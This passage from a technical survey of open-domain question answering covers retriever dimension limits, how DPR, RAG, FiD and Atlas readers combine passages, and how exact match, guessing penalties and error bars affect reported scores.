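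Weller and colleagues illustrate the formula with γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 in score. The second column below shows the minimum dimensions it gives for 10 million documents. The third column comes from one of the replies, *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026). It shows that when n is much larger than k, the gap can't exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions the vectors have.

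| Relevant documents per query (k) | Minimum dimensions for a gap of 0.2 | Largest gap possible in any number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 61 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 521 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 4,257 | 0.03 |

The figures in the lower rows are large by practical standards, since few systems use more than about 4,000 dimensions. Above k = 25, longer vectors would not help, because no number of dimensions can give every set a gap of 0.2. For smaller sets the minimum is modest. With DPR's 21 million passages and k = 20, the formula gives a minimum of 123 dimensions, and DPR uses 768, so this limit doesn't explain why DPR can't find Arve Furset's birthplace.

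To look for the practical limit, Weller and colleagues also skipped the encoders and adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents had a query that retrieved it, then added documents until this failed. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 768 dimensions can handle every pair among about 1.7 million documents. But the result depends on the training method. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) succeeded with far fewer dimensions by replacing the loss, which was the same kind as DPR's, with one that scores each query-document pair separately. They also prove that the number of dimensions needed for the largest possible gap grows only logarithmically with the collection's size.

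### The LIMIT test and the replies

Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT to test whether real retrievers run into such limits. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?". Each query has two correct profiles, and together the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 people.

The best single-vector models barely got 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100, while BM25's score was almost perfect. In a version with only the 46 relevant profiles, the best single-vector models placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in the top two, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the profiles and queries at once, made no mistakes. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for a Qwen3 retriever.

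S and colleagues showed that vectors of only 2k + 1 dimensions can represent any fixed set of queries with up to k relevant documents each. LIMIT has two relevant documents per query, so five dimensions are enough. Models with hundreds or thousands of dimensions therefore have more than they need, although Weller and colleagues blamed the number of dimensions for failures on LIMIT. However, the vectors in this result may separate relevant from irrelevant documents by a tiny margin, and nothing guarantees that an encoder could learn them.

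The alternative explanation is that LIMIT's long lists of unrelated items are unlike the text these models trained on. Weller and colleagues tested this by training a model on similar examples, and the share of correct profiles in its top ten rose only to 2.8%. When S and colleagues trained on part of LIMIT itself, the share rose from about 1% to about 40%, but the model's recall on MS MARCO fell by more than 40%. The difference in training data may explain some of the disagreement.

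Wikum and colleagues measured the two possible causes separately on LIMIT, BRIGHT and seven BEIR tasks. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for each query's best vector. Good query vectors usually existed, but the trained query encoders hadn't learned to produce them. The best vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly all of the 20 data sets, while the trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%.

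The document vectors may still be part of the problem. A search that is given the answer can pick out a document from a tight cluster, but an encoder given only the question may not be precise enough to do so. On EntityQuestions, spreading out the passage vectors improved DPR's results on birthplace questions much more than retraining the question encoder did.

Multi-vector retrievers such as ColBERT are a promising way around the problem. They store one vector per token, match each query token to its closest document token, and add up the scores. After training on LIMIT, a retriever of this type found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new queries in Wikum and colleagues' test, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Garg and Shiragur prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) that for some tasks a single vector must be exponentially large, while a manageable number of smaller vectors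 is enough. But storing several vectors per text makes the index larger and scoring slower, which matters for a collection of 21 million passages.

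## How fusion-in-decoder readers combine many passages

Even a good retriever returns many passages that don't answer the question, and the reader must produce one answer from the whole set. DPR's reader selects one passage and copies a span from it, while fusion-in-decoder (FiD) uses up to 100 passages as it generates the answer.

### Picking one passage

DPR's reader is another BERT-base network, separate from the two encoders. It reads the question together with one passage at a time and produces a vector for each token, plus one for the marker at the start of the text. Karpukhin and colleagues trained three more vectors, w_start, w_end and w_selected, to turn this output into probabilities:

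P_start(s) = e^(h_s · w_start) / sum over tokens t in the passage of e^(h_t · w_start)

P_end(s) = e^(h_s · w_end) / sum over tokens t in the passage of e^(h_t · w_end)

P_selected(i) = e^(m_i · w_selected) / sum over passages j of e^(m_j · w_selected)

Here h_s is the vector of token s, and m_i is the vector of the marker in passage i. A span's score is P_start of its first token multiplied by P_end of its last token. During training, the reader received one retrieved passage that contained the answer and 23 that did not. It learned to select the right passage and to find the answer wherever it occurred in that passage.

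The answer always comes from the passage with the highest P_selected. Suppose the reader has three passages for the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*. One passage has a P_selected of 0.4, and its best span is "Saruman". The other two have 0.3 each, and the best span in both is "Sauron". The reader answers "Saruman" because it doesn't take agreement between passages into account.

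Extra passages therefore help this reader only if one of them is better than all the others. DPR did best on NQ-Open with 50 passages, but using 10 lowered its score by only 0.7 points, to 40.8%.

### Summing over passages

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, add up the evidence from different passages. Their system, RAG, combines DPR's retriever with BART-large, a language model with 400 million parameters that writes its answers. BART reads the question with one passage at a time and gives each possible answer a probability. One version of the system, RAG-Sequence, then averages these probabilities over the retrieved passages:

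P(answer) = sum over passages z of P(z) × P(answer | question, z)

P(z) is the passage's exponentiated retrieval score divided by the sum of those scores over the retrieved passages. If the three passages in the example have P(z) values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and BART assigns probability 1 to the name in each, "Sauron" gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and "Saruman" gets 0.4, so RAG answers "Sauron", the name that two passages support.

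The other version, RAG-Token, averages over the passages separately for each token of the answer:

P(answer) = product over tokens i of (sum over passages z of P(z) × P(token i | question, z, earlier tokens))

Suppose an answer has two tokens and the retriever gives two passages a probability of 0.5 each. With the first passage, BART gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. With the second passage, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because a different passage can supply each token.

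This flexibility made little difference on NQ-Open, where answers are short. RAG-Sequence scored 44.5% and RAG-Token 44.1%. RAG-Token did better at writing *Jeopardy!* clues, which often combine two facts.

RAG also answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of its passages contained the answer string. An extractive reader would score zero on those questions. Some of the correct answers may come from clues in the passages and others from information stored in BART's parameters.

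In both versions of RAG, BART processes only one passage at a time, so it can't use a fact from one passage to interpret another or detect that two passages disagree. RAG combines the passages only after BART has assigned its probabilities.

### Fusion in the decoder, step by step

FiD is built on T5, which has two parts. Its encoder turns the input text into vectors, and its decoder uses them to write the output. Izacard and Grave kept both parts and changed only how the passages go in:

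1. The retriever finds 100 passages.
2. For each passage, FiD joins the question, the article title and the passage into one text, with a label before each part, and cuts it off at 250 tokens.
3. The encoder processes each of the 100 texts separately and produces one vector per token.
4. FiD puts all these vectors end to end, which makes a sequence of up to 25,000.
5. The decoder writes the answer one token at a time and can draw on the whole sequence at each step.

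The fusion happens in the last step, through a calculation called cross-attention. The decoder computes a vector Q from what it has written so far. It also computes two vectors, K_j and V_j, from each encoder vector j, and combines them as follows:

weight of j = e^(Q · K_j) / sum over all m of e^(Q · K_m)

result = sum over all j of (weight of j) × V_j

The sum in the first formula covers every token of every passage, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the others. In DPR's reader, the start and end probabilities instead each add up to 1 within a single passage. FiD's decoder can use both mentions of "Sauron" at once, along with what the third passage says about Saruman. The decoder repeats this calculation in each of its layers, with several sets of learned parameters per layer.

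Encoding the passages separately takes much less computation than encoding them as one text, because the encoder's attention compares every token in a text with every token in the same text. A text of 250 tokens requires 250 × 250 = 62,500 comparisons, so 100 separate texts require 6.25 million. A single text of 25,000 tokens would require 625 million, 100 times as many. Doubling the number of passages doubles the comparisons for separate encoding but quadruples them for joint encoding. The decoder adds only 25,000 comparisons for each token it writes, or 125,000 for a five-token answer. All these counts are for one set of attention weights in one layer.

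FiD still took a lot of compute to train. Training with 100 passages per question took 425 GPU-hours and reached 46.5% on the development set. Izacard and Grave reached 46.0% in 147 GPU-hours by training with fewer passages per question, then using 100 for the final 1,000 steps.

The order of the passages doesn't matter. The encoder numbers positions separately in each text, so the joined sequence contains no information about a passage's rank. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) therefore did not shuffle the passages in their experiments for *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*. FiD also ignores the retrieval scores, which RAG uses as weights. The retriever affects the answer only by deciding which 100 passages the reader gets.

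### Does the reader really combine evidence?

FiD scored 48.2% on NQ-Open with T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, and 51.4% with T5-large, which has 770 million. The T5-base version beat RAG with a reader a little over half the size of RAG's, so reader size doesn't explain the improvement.

Retrieval was also a good substitute for model size. The larger FiD model scored 44.1% with BM25 instead of DPR, compared with 36.6% for closed-book T5 with 11 billion parameters, a figure slightly above the 35.2% that Roberts and colleagues report. Izacard and Grave, who make this comparison, note that the two systems need about as much memory as each other once the text of Wikipedia is included.

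A cleaner test changes only the number of passages the reader receives. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues ran this test in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever* (2021), using their own base-size version of FiD. It scored 25.1% with no passages, 38.4% with one and 48.3% with 50. The first passage therefore added 13.3 points, and the other 49 together added 9.9.

Izacard and Grave found that FiD gained 3.5 points on the development set when they increased the number of passages from 10 to 100. They took this as evidence that FiD is good at combining information, since most extractive readers stopped improving at 10 to 20 passages. But a larger set is also more likely to contain the answer. DPR's top-k accuracy rises by 7 points between 20 passages and 100, so FiD could gain several points just by finding the one good passage among many.

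In *R2-D2*, Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues (2021) argue that combining evidence across passages is "either not learned or not necessary" on data sets like Natural Questions. Their extractive reader processed 128 passages independently and scored 50.8%, while their version of FiD scored 49.9% with about twice as many parameters. But they gave FiD only 25 passages to save memory, and the original FiD reached 51.4% with 100. The result mainly shows that the early extractive readers were weak. The R2-D2 extractive reader started from ELECTRA, a stronger language model than BERT, and trained on far more passages per question than the early readers did.

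Stronger evidence for fusion comes from *FiE* (fusion in encoder), an extractive reader by Kedia, Zaidi and Lee (2022). It adds ten tokens that can attend to every token in every passage. The tokens of a passage can attend to one another and to these ten, which carry information between passages. This adds only about 10% to the computation. FiE also compares candidate spans across all the passages and adds up the probabilities of those with the same wording, which would favour "Sauron" in the earlier example.

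| Version of the reader, with ELECTRA-base | Exact match on NQ-Open |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 45.7% |
| Spans compared and added up across passages | 48.0% |
| Extra tokens that link the passages | 48.9% |
| Both | 54.9% |

When the reader already compares spans across passages, linking the passages adds another 6.9 points. Both versions use the same model and passages, so the gain can't come from a better chance of seeing the answer. Combining evidence therefore seems to help on NQ-Open, although it doesn't require a decoder. With the larger ELECTRA model, FiE scored 58.4%.

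Extractive and generative readers also make different mistakes, so R2-D2 uses both. A reranker reorders 200 passages from DPR, and an extractive reader proposes spans from the best 24. FiD then gives each span a probability, and a small trained formula combines the scores from all the components. Finally, a classifier chooses between the best span and an answer FiD generates freely. The full system scored 55.0%, or 55.9% with a better retriever. Fajcik and colleagues found that combining the two types of reader helped at least twice as much as averaging several models of one type.

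### Training the retriever from the reader

DPR's retriever is trained on passages that people have marked, or on passages that contain the answer string but may not support the answer. A reader trained to answer questions might provide a better training signal.

In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) use the decoder's attention to score each passage. They average the raw cross-attention scores, Q · K_j, over all the passage's tokens and all layers when FiD generates the first token of its answer. As a first check, they cut the reader's 100 passages to 10. Keeping DPR's top 10 lowered the reader's score from 48.2% to 42.9%, but keeping the 10 with the highest attention scores lowered it only to 46.8%.

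They then trained the retriever to reproduce these scores. In their method, FiD-KD (for "knowledge distillation"), both the attention scores and the retrieval scores become shares that add up to 1, and the loss measures how far apart they are:

loss = sum over passages of G × log(G / S)

G is a passage's share of the reader's attention, and S is the share the retriever assigns it. If the reader's shares for three passages are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the retriever's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the loss is 0.63. The loss is zero when the shares match. The improved retriever then finds new passages, a new reader trains on them, and the cycle can repeat.

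FiD-KD needs no marked passages, though a good starting point helps. Two rounds of training that started with BM25's passages raised top-20 accuracy on the development set from 59.3% to 80.4%. Three rounds that started with an untrained BERT retriever raised it from 4.8% to 67.8%. Starting with DPR's passages gave the best results, with a top-20 accuracy of 84.3% on the test set and exact match scores of 50.1% with T5-base and 54.4% with T5-large. Later papers report slightly different exact match scores for FiD-KD, from 49.6% for the smaller model to 54.7% for a larger one that also searched Wikipedia's lists.

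Sachan and colleagues replaced the cycles with a single training run. Their method, EMDR², trains the reader on all the retrieved passages together, as in FiD. To train the retriever, it also asks the reader how probable the correct answer is with each passage alone, and maximises:

log (sum over passages z of P(correct answer | question, z) × P(z))

Suppose the retriever gives passage A a share of 0.8 and passage B a share of 0.2, while the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 with A and 0.9 with B. The weighted sum is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. Passage B contributes 69% of it despite its small share, so training raises B's retrieval score. RAG-Sequence uses the same formula, but here it trains only the retriever, so the reader doesn't have to adapt to one passage at a time.

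EMDR² scored 52.5% with a base-size reader and 50 passages, compared with 48.3% for the same team's version of FiD with DPR. Before training, its retriever had seen no labelled questions and found an answer string in its top 50 passages for 66.4% of development questions. Training raised this to 86.3%, the same figure it reached when it started from DPR. Marked passages evidently give the retriever a better starting point but no lasting advantage. The drawback, as with REALM, is that a second process has to keep re-encoding the collection during training.

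### Atlas

*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) combined FiD with the Contriever retriever and enlarged the reader to 11 billion parameters. Before training on questions, the model was trained to fill in missing stretches of text using retrieved passages. The retriever was trained alongside the reader to assign each passage a probability in proportion to how likely that passage made the correct text.

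Atlas compared four ways of training the retriever, including attention distillation, the EMDR² objective and a method that removes one passage at a time and measures how much worse the reader does. None was consistently best. Pretraining the reader with retrieved passages mattered much more. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter reader and only 64 training questions, the model scored 9.0% on a filtered version of Natural Questions without joint pretraining, 39.9% with pretraining but a fixed retriever, and 45.0% with pretraining and the chosen retriever loss. Most of the benefit seems to come from the reader learning to use passages.

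The full-size Atlas model scored 42.4% on NQ-Open after training on 64 questions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6% with 64 examples in its prompt. After training on the whole training set, Atlas scored 60.4% when it searched web pages and a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia, and 64.0% when it searched only a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| System | How the reader uses passages | Parameters in the reader | Exact match on NQ-Open |
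|---|---|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | no passages | 11 billion | 36.6% |
| DPR | copies a span from one passage | 110 million | 41.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | writes from each passage and sums | 400 million | 44.5% |
| FiD, base | fusion in the decoder | 220 million | 48.2% |
| FiD, large | fusion in the decoder | 770 million | 51.4% |
| EMDR² | FiD, trained together with the retriever | 220 million | 52.5% |
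| FiD-KD, large | FiD, with a retriever trained on its attention | 770 million | 54.4% |
| R2-D2 | extractive reader and FiD combined | 1.29 billion (whole system) | 55.9% |
| FiE, large | copies a span, with fusion in the encoder | 330 million | 58.4% |
| Atlas, 2021 Wikipedia and web pages | FiD, trained together with the retriever | 11 billion | 60.4% |
| Atlas, 2018 Wikipedia | FiD, trained together with the retriever | 11 billion | 64.0% |

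The two Atlas rows suggest that small gaps elsewhere in the table could come from different copies of Wikipedia rather than better methods. Izacard and colleagues tested copies from five dates and kept the rest of the method the same. The score was 63.2% with the copy from December 2017, peaked with December 2018, and was 4.4 points below that peak, at 59.6%, with December 2021. That drop is larger than the gap between FiD and FiD-KD at the same size. As an example of an outdated answer, they give the question "when did ireland last beat england at twickenham". The data set's answer is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022.

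Atlas also kept Wikipedia's lists and infoboxes, which the standard corpus leaves out. Many annotators took their answers from tables, so some of Atlas's lead may come from this extra text rather than from a better reader. These totals also don't separate new questions from those that closely match a training question.

### How training passages shape the reader

FiD learns how much to rely on its passages from its training passages. Akimoto and colleagues trained base-size readers on sets of ten passages, of which one, two or three were relevant, and tested the readers on sets of each type. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained the answer and a trained reader could get the answer from that passage alone.

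| Relevant passages in training | Tested with 1 of 10 relevant | Tested with 2 of 10 | Tested with 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 69.8% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| 2 of 10 | 65.0% | 85.5% | 92.2% |
| 3 of 10 | 53.9% | 83.4% | 93.0% |
| A mixture of all three | 68.3% | 84.6% | 90.7% |

These exact match scores are much higher than normal because every question had at least one relevant passage. Each reader did best in the conditions it was trained in. When only one passage was relevant, a reader trained with three relevant passages scored 15.9 points below the best reader. A reader trained on a mixture of conditions avoided large losses but was never quite the best in any one of them. The share of training passages that were relevant mattered much more than the number of passages.

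The readers differed in how strongly their attention favored relevant passages. Akimoto and colleagues gave them 60 passages, three of which were relevant. Equal attention would give those three 5% of the total. In the ninth of the decoder's 12 layers, they received 21.8% from the reader trained with one relevant passage in ten, but 11.3% from the reader trained with three in ten. When the researchers forced the readers to divide attention between relevant and irrelevant passages in the same way, the differences in their scores shrank, so attention accounts for at least part of those differences.

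This suggests a fix that requires no retraining. Akimoto and colleagues adjust each passage's share of attention with a temperature T:

new share = (old share)^(1/T) / sum over all passages of (old share)^(1/T)

At a temperature of T = 2, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0.5, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A higher temperature helps a reader that is too selective for its new passages, and a lower one helps a reader that isn't selective enough. Choosing the right value still requires questions with known answers. The experiments covered only T5-base, so larger readers may be less sensitive.

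A FiD reader may need retraining when the retriever changes. If the new retriever finds a larger number of relevant passages, a reader trained on the old retriever's results may use only a few of them. Comparing the retrievers with the old reader could then understate the improvement.

### Long prompts and what remains of FiD

Encoding passages separately let FiD read 25,000 tokens, far too many for the language models of 2020 to read as one text. ELECTRA, for example, had trained on inputs of at most 512 tokens. When Kedia and colleagues used it to read ten passages joined into one input of about 1,500 tokens, they got 41.6%, compared with 49.1% for FiE with ten passages. They suspect that the model had not learned to handle the later positions. The problem is less pressing now because current large language models train on much longer inputs, and 25,000 tokens fit easily in a prompt.

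Most of these models also have no separate encoder and use the same network to read the prompt and write the answer, so FiD's split between encoder and decoder doesn't fit them without changes. Putting the passages in the prompt works with an existing model, even one whose weights are private, while a FiD reader needs thousands of training steps.

Long prompts are more convenient than FiD, but they don't reduce computation for a model of the same size. In a left-to-right model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives about 312 million pairs for 25,000 tokens. That is half as many as full joint encoding but still 50 times as many as FiD. The order of the passages also matters again, since *Lost in the Middle* found that a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears in the prompt.

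The term "retrieval-augmented generation" now covers more than the system it was coined for. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) uses it for any framework that combines a neural retriever with a text generator. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) still presents the RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token formulas as the basic workflow. But a model with all the passages in one prompt can compare them as it writes instead of averaging over separate readings, which makes it closer to FiD than to the original RAG.

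Using a reader's attention to judge passages has also spread beyond FiD. *Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) uses FiD's cross-attention scores to rerank passages without any training on ranking. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) adapts Atlas to a language model with no separate encoder and therefore no cross-attention, so the retriever learns from how strongly the answer's tokens attend to each document in the prompt.

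## How exact match is computed and what it counts

Many of the systems described so far score within a point or two of each other in exact match (EM). One point on the NQ-Open test set is about 36 of its 3,610 questions, and small scoring decisions can change a system's score by more than that.

### From an answer to a score

Rajpurkar and colleagues defined exact match for SQuAD in 2016, and Izacard and Grave apply the same rule to NQ-Open. The official SQuAD scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts on its site for sharing models and data, works like this:

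1. Put the answer and every reference answer in lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation marks.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce any run of spaces to one space.
5. Give the answer 1 if it is now identical to any of the references, and 0 if it is not.
6. Average over all questions and multiply by 100.

The script also calculates token F1, a more lenient score that gives part marks for shared words. After the same clean-up, it counts the words that the answer and the reference have in common, in any order:

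precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

Word-level F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The official Natural Questions score uses the same formula but counts whole answers instead of words. If a question has several reference answers, the question's F1 is the highest score against any one of them.

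A question in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' paper about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle drew 11 distinct correct answers. If the only reference is "to the lungs", the answer "the lungs" gets an exact match of 0, because the clean-up removes "the" and leaves "lungs" to be compared with "to lungs". Precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. Answering in a full sentence can lower F1 further. If the reference is "1995", the answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" has seven words after the clean-up and only one matches, so exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.25.

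Some other results of the clean-up are less obvious.

| Answer | Reference | After the clean-up | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jet black | jet-black | jet black / jetblack | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | zero | 0 / zero | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Cook | Timothy Donald Cook | tim cook / timothy donald cook | 0 | 0.40 |
| Robin Cook | Timothy Donald Cook | robin cook / timothy donald cook | 0 | 0.40 |
| vitamin | vitamin A | vitamin / vitamin | 1 | 1 |
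| 695 | 69.5 | 695 / 695 | 1 | 1 |

"Jet-black" is the Natural Questions answer for the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair. Deleting the hyphen turns it into "jetblack", which shares no words with "jet black". *Quasar* (2017), which introduced two question-answering data sets, reports that human testers lost marks for entering "0" instead of "zero". The Tim Cook example is from *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021), where a reader gave that name for the chief executive of Apple. F1 gives the name some credit, but gives the same credit to Robin Cook, a British politician. In the last two rows, the clean-up makes a wrong answer identical to the reference, which is probably rare.

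People don't score 100% on these measures either. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one person's SQuAD answers with other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

### Choices that change the score

Some questions ask for several answers at once. The usual NQ-Open rule accepts any one of them, so "Ringo Starr" is a correct answer to "Who are the members of the Beatles?". Roberts and colleagues also tried a rule closer to the official Natural Questions evaluation, under which T5 had to give the complete set of answers listed by any one annotator, in this case all four Beatles. The 11-billion-parameter version of T5, trained separately for each rule, scored 34.8% under the first and 36.2% under the second. The score was probably higher under the stricter rule because that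 rule leaves out questions that only one of the five annotators answered.

The number of references affects the score too. Of the 25 annotators who saw the question about the right ventricle, 20 gave a short answer, and eight of those wrote "the lungs" or "lungs". If one of the 20, chosen at random, supplied the reference, a system that answered "lungs" would have a 40% chance of being marked right. If five of the 20, chosen at random, supplied references, the chance would be 95%.

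Si and colleagues automatically looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a public database of facts, and added every alternative name listed there. This raised the average number of references per question from 1.74 to 13.04, but the exact match score of a BERT reader rose only from 34.9% to 36.4%. They checked 50 of the answers newly marked correct and found that 48 were right. On TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are names of entities, the Freebase names added 2.4 points, and the alternative names from Wikipedia that come with the data set added 4.8.

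The gain on Natural Questions is small compared with the 11.7 points that DPR lost when Min and colleagues accepted only the first reference for each question. A database of names can supply "Tim Cook", but it can't supply "lungs" as an alternative to "to the lungs", and it doesn't cover questions with more than one interpretation. References from additional annotators help with both problems.

Answer format also affects language models' exact match scores. A reader trained on NQ-Open learns the usual length and style of the reference answers along with their content. A general-purpose model often answers in sentences, so its score depends heavily on whether the prompt asks for a few words. Many researchers also have a program extract the answer before scoring it. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a study of when revising an answer helps, the program looks for a line that starts with "Final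 answer:", and malformed or truncated output counts as wrong even if it states the right fact.

A looser rule accepts any answer that contains a reference. The sentence about Michael Jordan then counts as correct, but so does "either 1994 or 1995", and a long answer that names many candidates has a good chance of including the right one. If the program compares characters instead of words, "Russia" contains "US". A function in llmp, a Python library, also accepts any answer contained in a reference, so "19" would count as correct when the reference is "1995". Scores under these rules are not comparable with exact match scores.

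### Wrong answers cost nothing

In the SQuAD script, an unanswered question scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore never lowers a system's score, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right adds 0.05 points on average. When researchers use exact match as a training reward, as they now do for some search agents, it directly encourages the model to guess.

Other contests discourage guessing. In Quizbowl, a trivia format for school and college teams, a player who interrupts the question with a wrong answer loses points. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, apply a similar penalty to language models. Their test has 6,000 difficult factual questions, which models must answer without searching. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted, and the main score is:

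index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A guess that is right with probability p now changes the score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is above one half. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right.

Suppose two systems can each answer 40 out of 100 questions without guessing. The first leaves the other 60 blank, while the second guesses and gets six of them right.

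| System | Exact match | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves 60 blank | 40% | 40 | 0% |
| Guesses 60, gets 6 right | 46% | −8 | 100% |

The penalty changed the ranking of real models in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus 36%, but Claude had the highest index, 4.8, because GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of the test from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures, with 79% correct and an index of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

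A penalty can favor models that don't answer. A model that never answered would score 0 on the index, enough for fourth place among the 36 models tested in 2025. The index and the hallucination rate are therefore informative only alongside the share of correct answers.

### How large a gap has to be

Even with fixed rules, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of similar ones. When each answer scores 0 or 1, the uncertainty is:

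standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

95% interval = score ± 1.96 × standard error

At an exact match of 50% on 3,610 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,610), or 0.83 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 points either way. On 301 questions, few enough to mark by hand, the interval is 5.6 points either way. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is reasonable for separate search queries but less so for SQuAD, where several questions share a paragraph.

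The difference between two systems is more uncertain than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. If only the two totals are known, the standard errors combine as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two systems near 50% on NQ-Open, the interval around the difference extends 2.3 points either way.

But both systems answered the same questions, and a set that is unusually easy for one is probably easy for the other as well. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by looking at the difference on each question. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, contribute a difference of zero. Suppose system A scores 50% and system B 52%, and they disagree on 20% of the questions, with B alone right on 11% and A alone right on 9%:

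standard error of the difference = √((0.20 − 0.02²) / 3,610) = 0.74 points

The paired formula gives an interval of 2 ± 1.5 points, which excludes zero. With the unpaired formula, the interval would be 2 ± 2.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

Readers usually can't make this calculation themselves, because published totals don't show how often two systems disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of language models and gives a rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, a lead of less than about 1.6 points on NQ-Open could easily be due to chance, and DPR's lead over REALM is only 1.1 points. For that lead to be statistically significant, the two systems would have to disagree on fewer than about 11% of the questions, which is unlikely for such different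 designs. The rule comes from much newer models, though, so it is only a rough guide for systems from 2020.

Language models add another source of error because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that this variation usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging over several answers per question reduces it. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the scores of a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one with averaging.

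Comparing many systems also makes chance differences more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K systems form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the 11 systems in the table of readers above form 55. If all 11 were equally good, about three pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level. Yet *evalci* (2026), which introduced a software library for such calculations, finds that researchers have mostly reported scores without error bars.

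More questions would help if they distinguish good systems from bad ones. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, simulated how many questions are needed to separate two systems with 95% confidence. About 2,500 were enough when every question was useful, but about 15,000 were needed when three quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly annotated. NQ-Open has 3,610 questions, much closer to the lower figure, and many of them have faulty reference answers.

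### The case for exact match

Exact match takes almost no computing power and no human labour, so researchers can score thousands of answers after every training run. Srivastava and Memon consider this simplicity the main strength of measures based on wording. Exact match is also repeatable, since anyone who runs the same script on the same answers and references will get the same score.

When a language model grades the answers instead, its verdicts can depend on which model it is and how the prompt is worded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this effect in tasks about safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors, which ignore the choice of grader and prompt, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

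Exact match verdicts are also hard to dispute, because anyone can check them by comparing two strings. Human judges can be fairer but need a procedure for disputes. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe a *Jeopardy!* contestant who answered "endoscope" to a clue about a fibre-optic surgical instrument. The host's card had a more specific term, and a panel of judges had to rule that "endoscope" was also acceptable.

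Exact match marks many correct answers wrong, but, as with faulty reference answers, a comparison can still be fair if both systems lose the same points. *Quasar* makes a similar argument after its example of "0" and "zero". The argument holds best when the systems phrase their answers in similar ways, but it can fail even when the systems are closely related. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger compared two versions of XLNet, a language model, whose F1 scores on SQuAD were almost four points apart. They examined 100 questions on which the newer version had scored higher and judged about two thirds of these wins spurious, mostly because the two answers were essentially identical.

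When Voorhees and Tice built the TREC question-answering collection in 2000, they considered automatic scoring good enough for experiments within one organisation, where the developers probably understand its limits. But they had found no satisfactory way to score new systems from elsewhere.

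## What people and model graders find when they re-mark the answers

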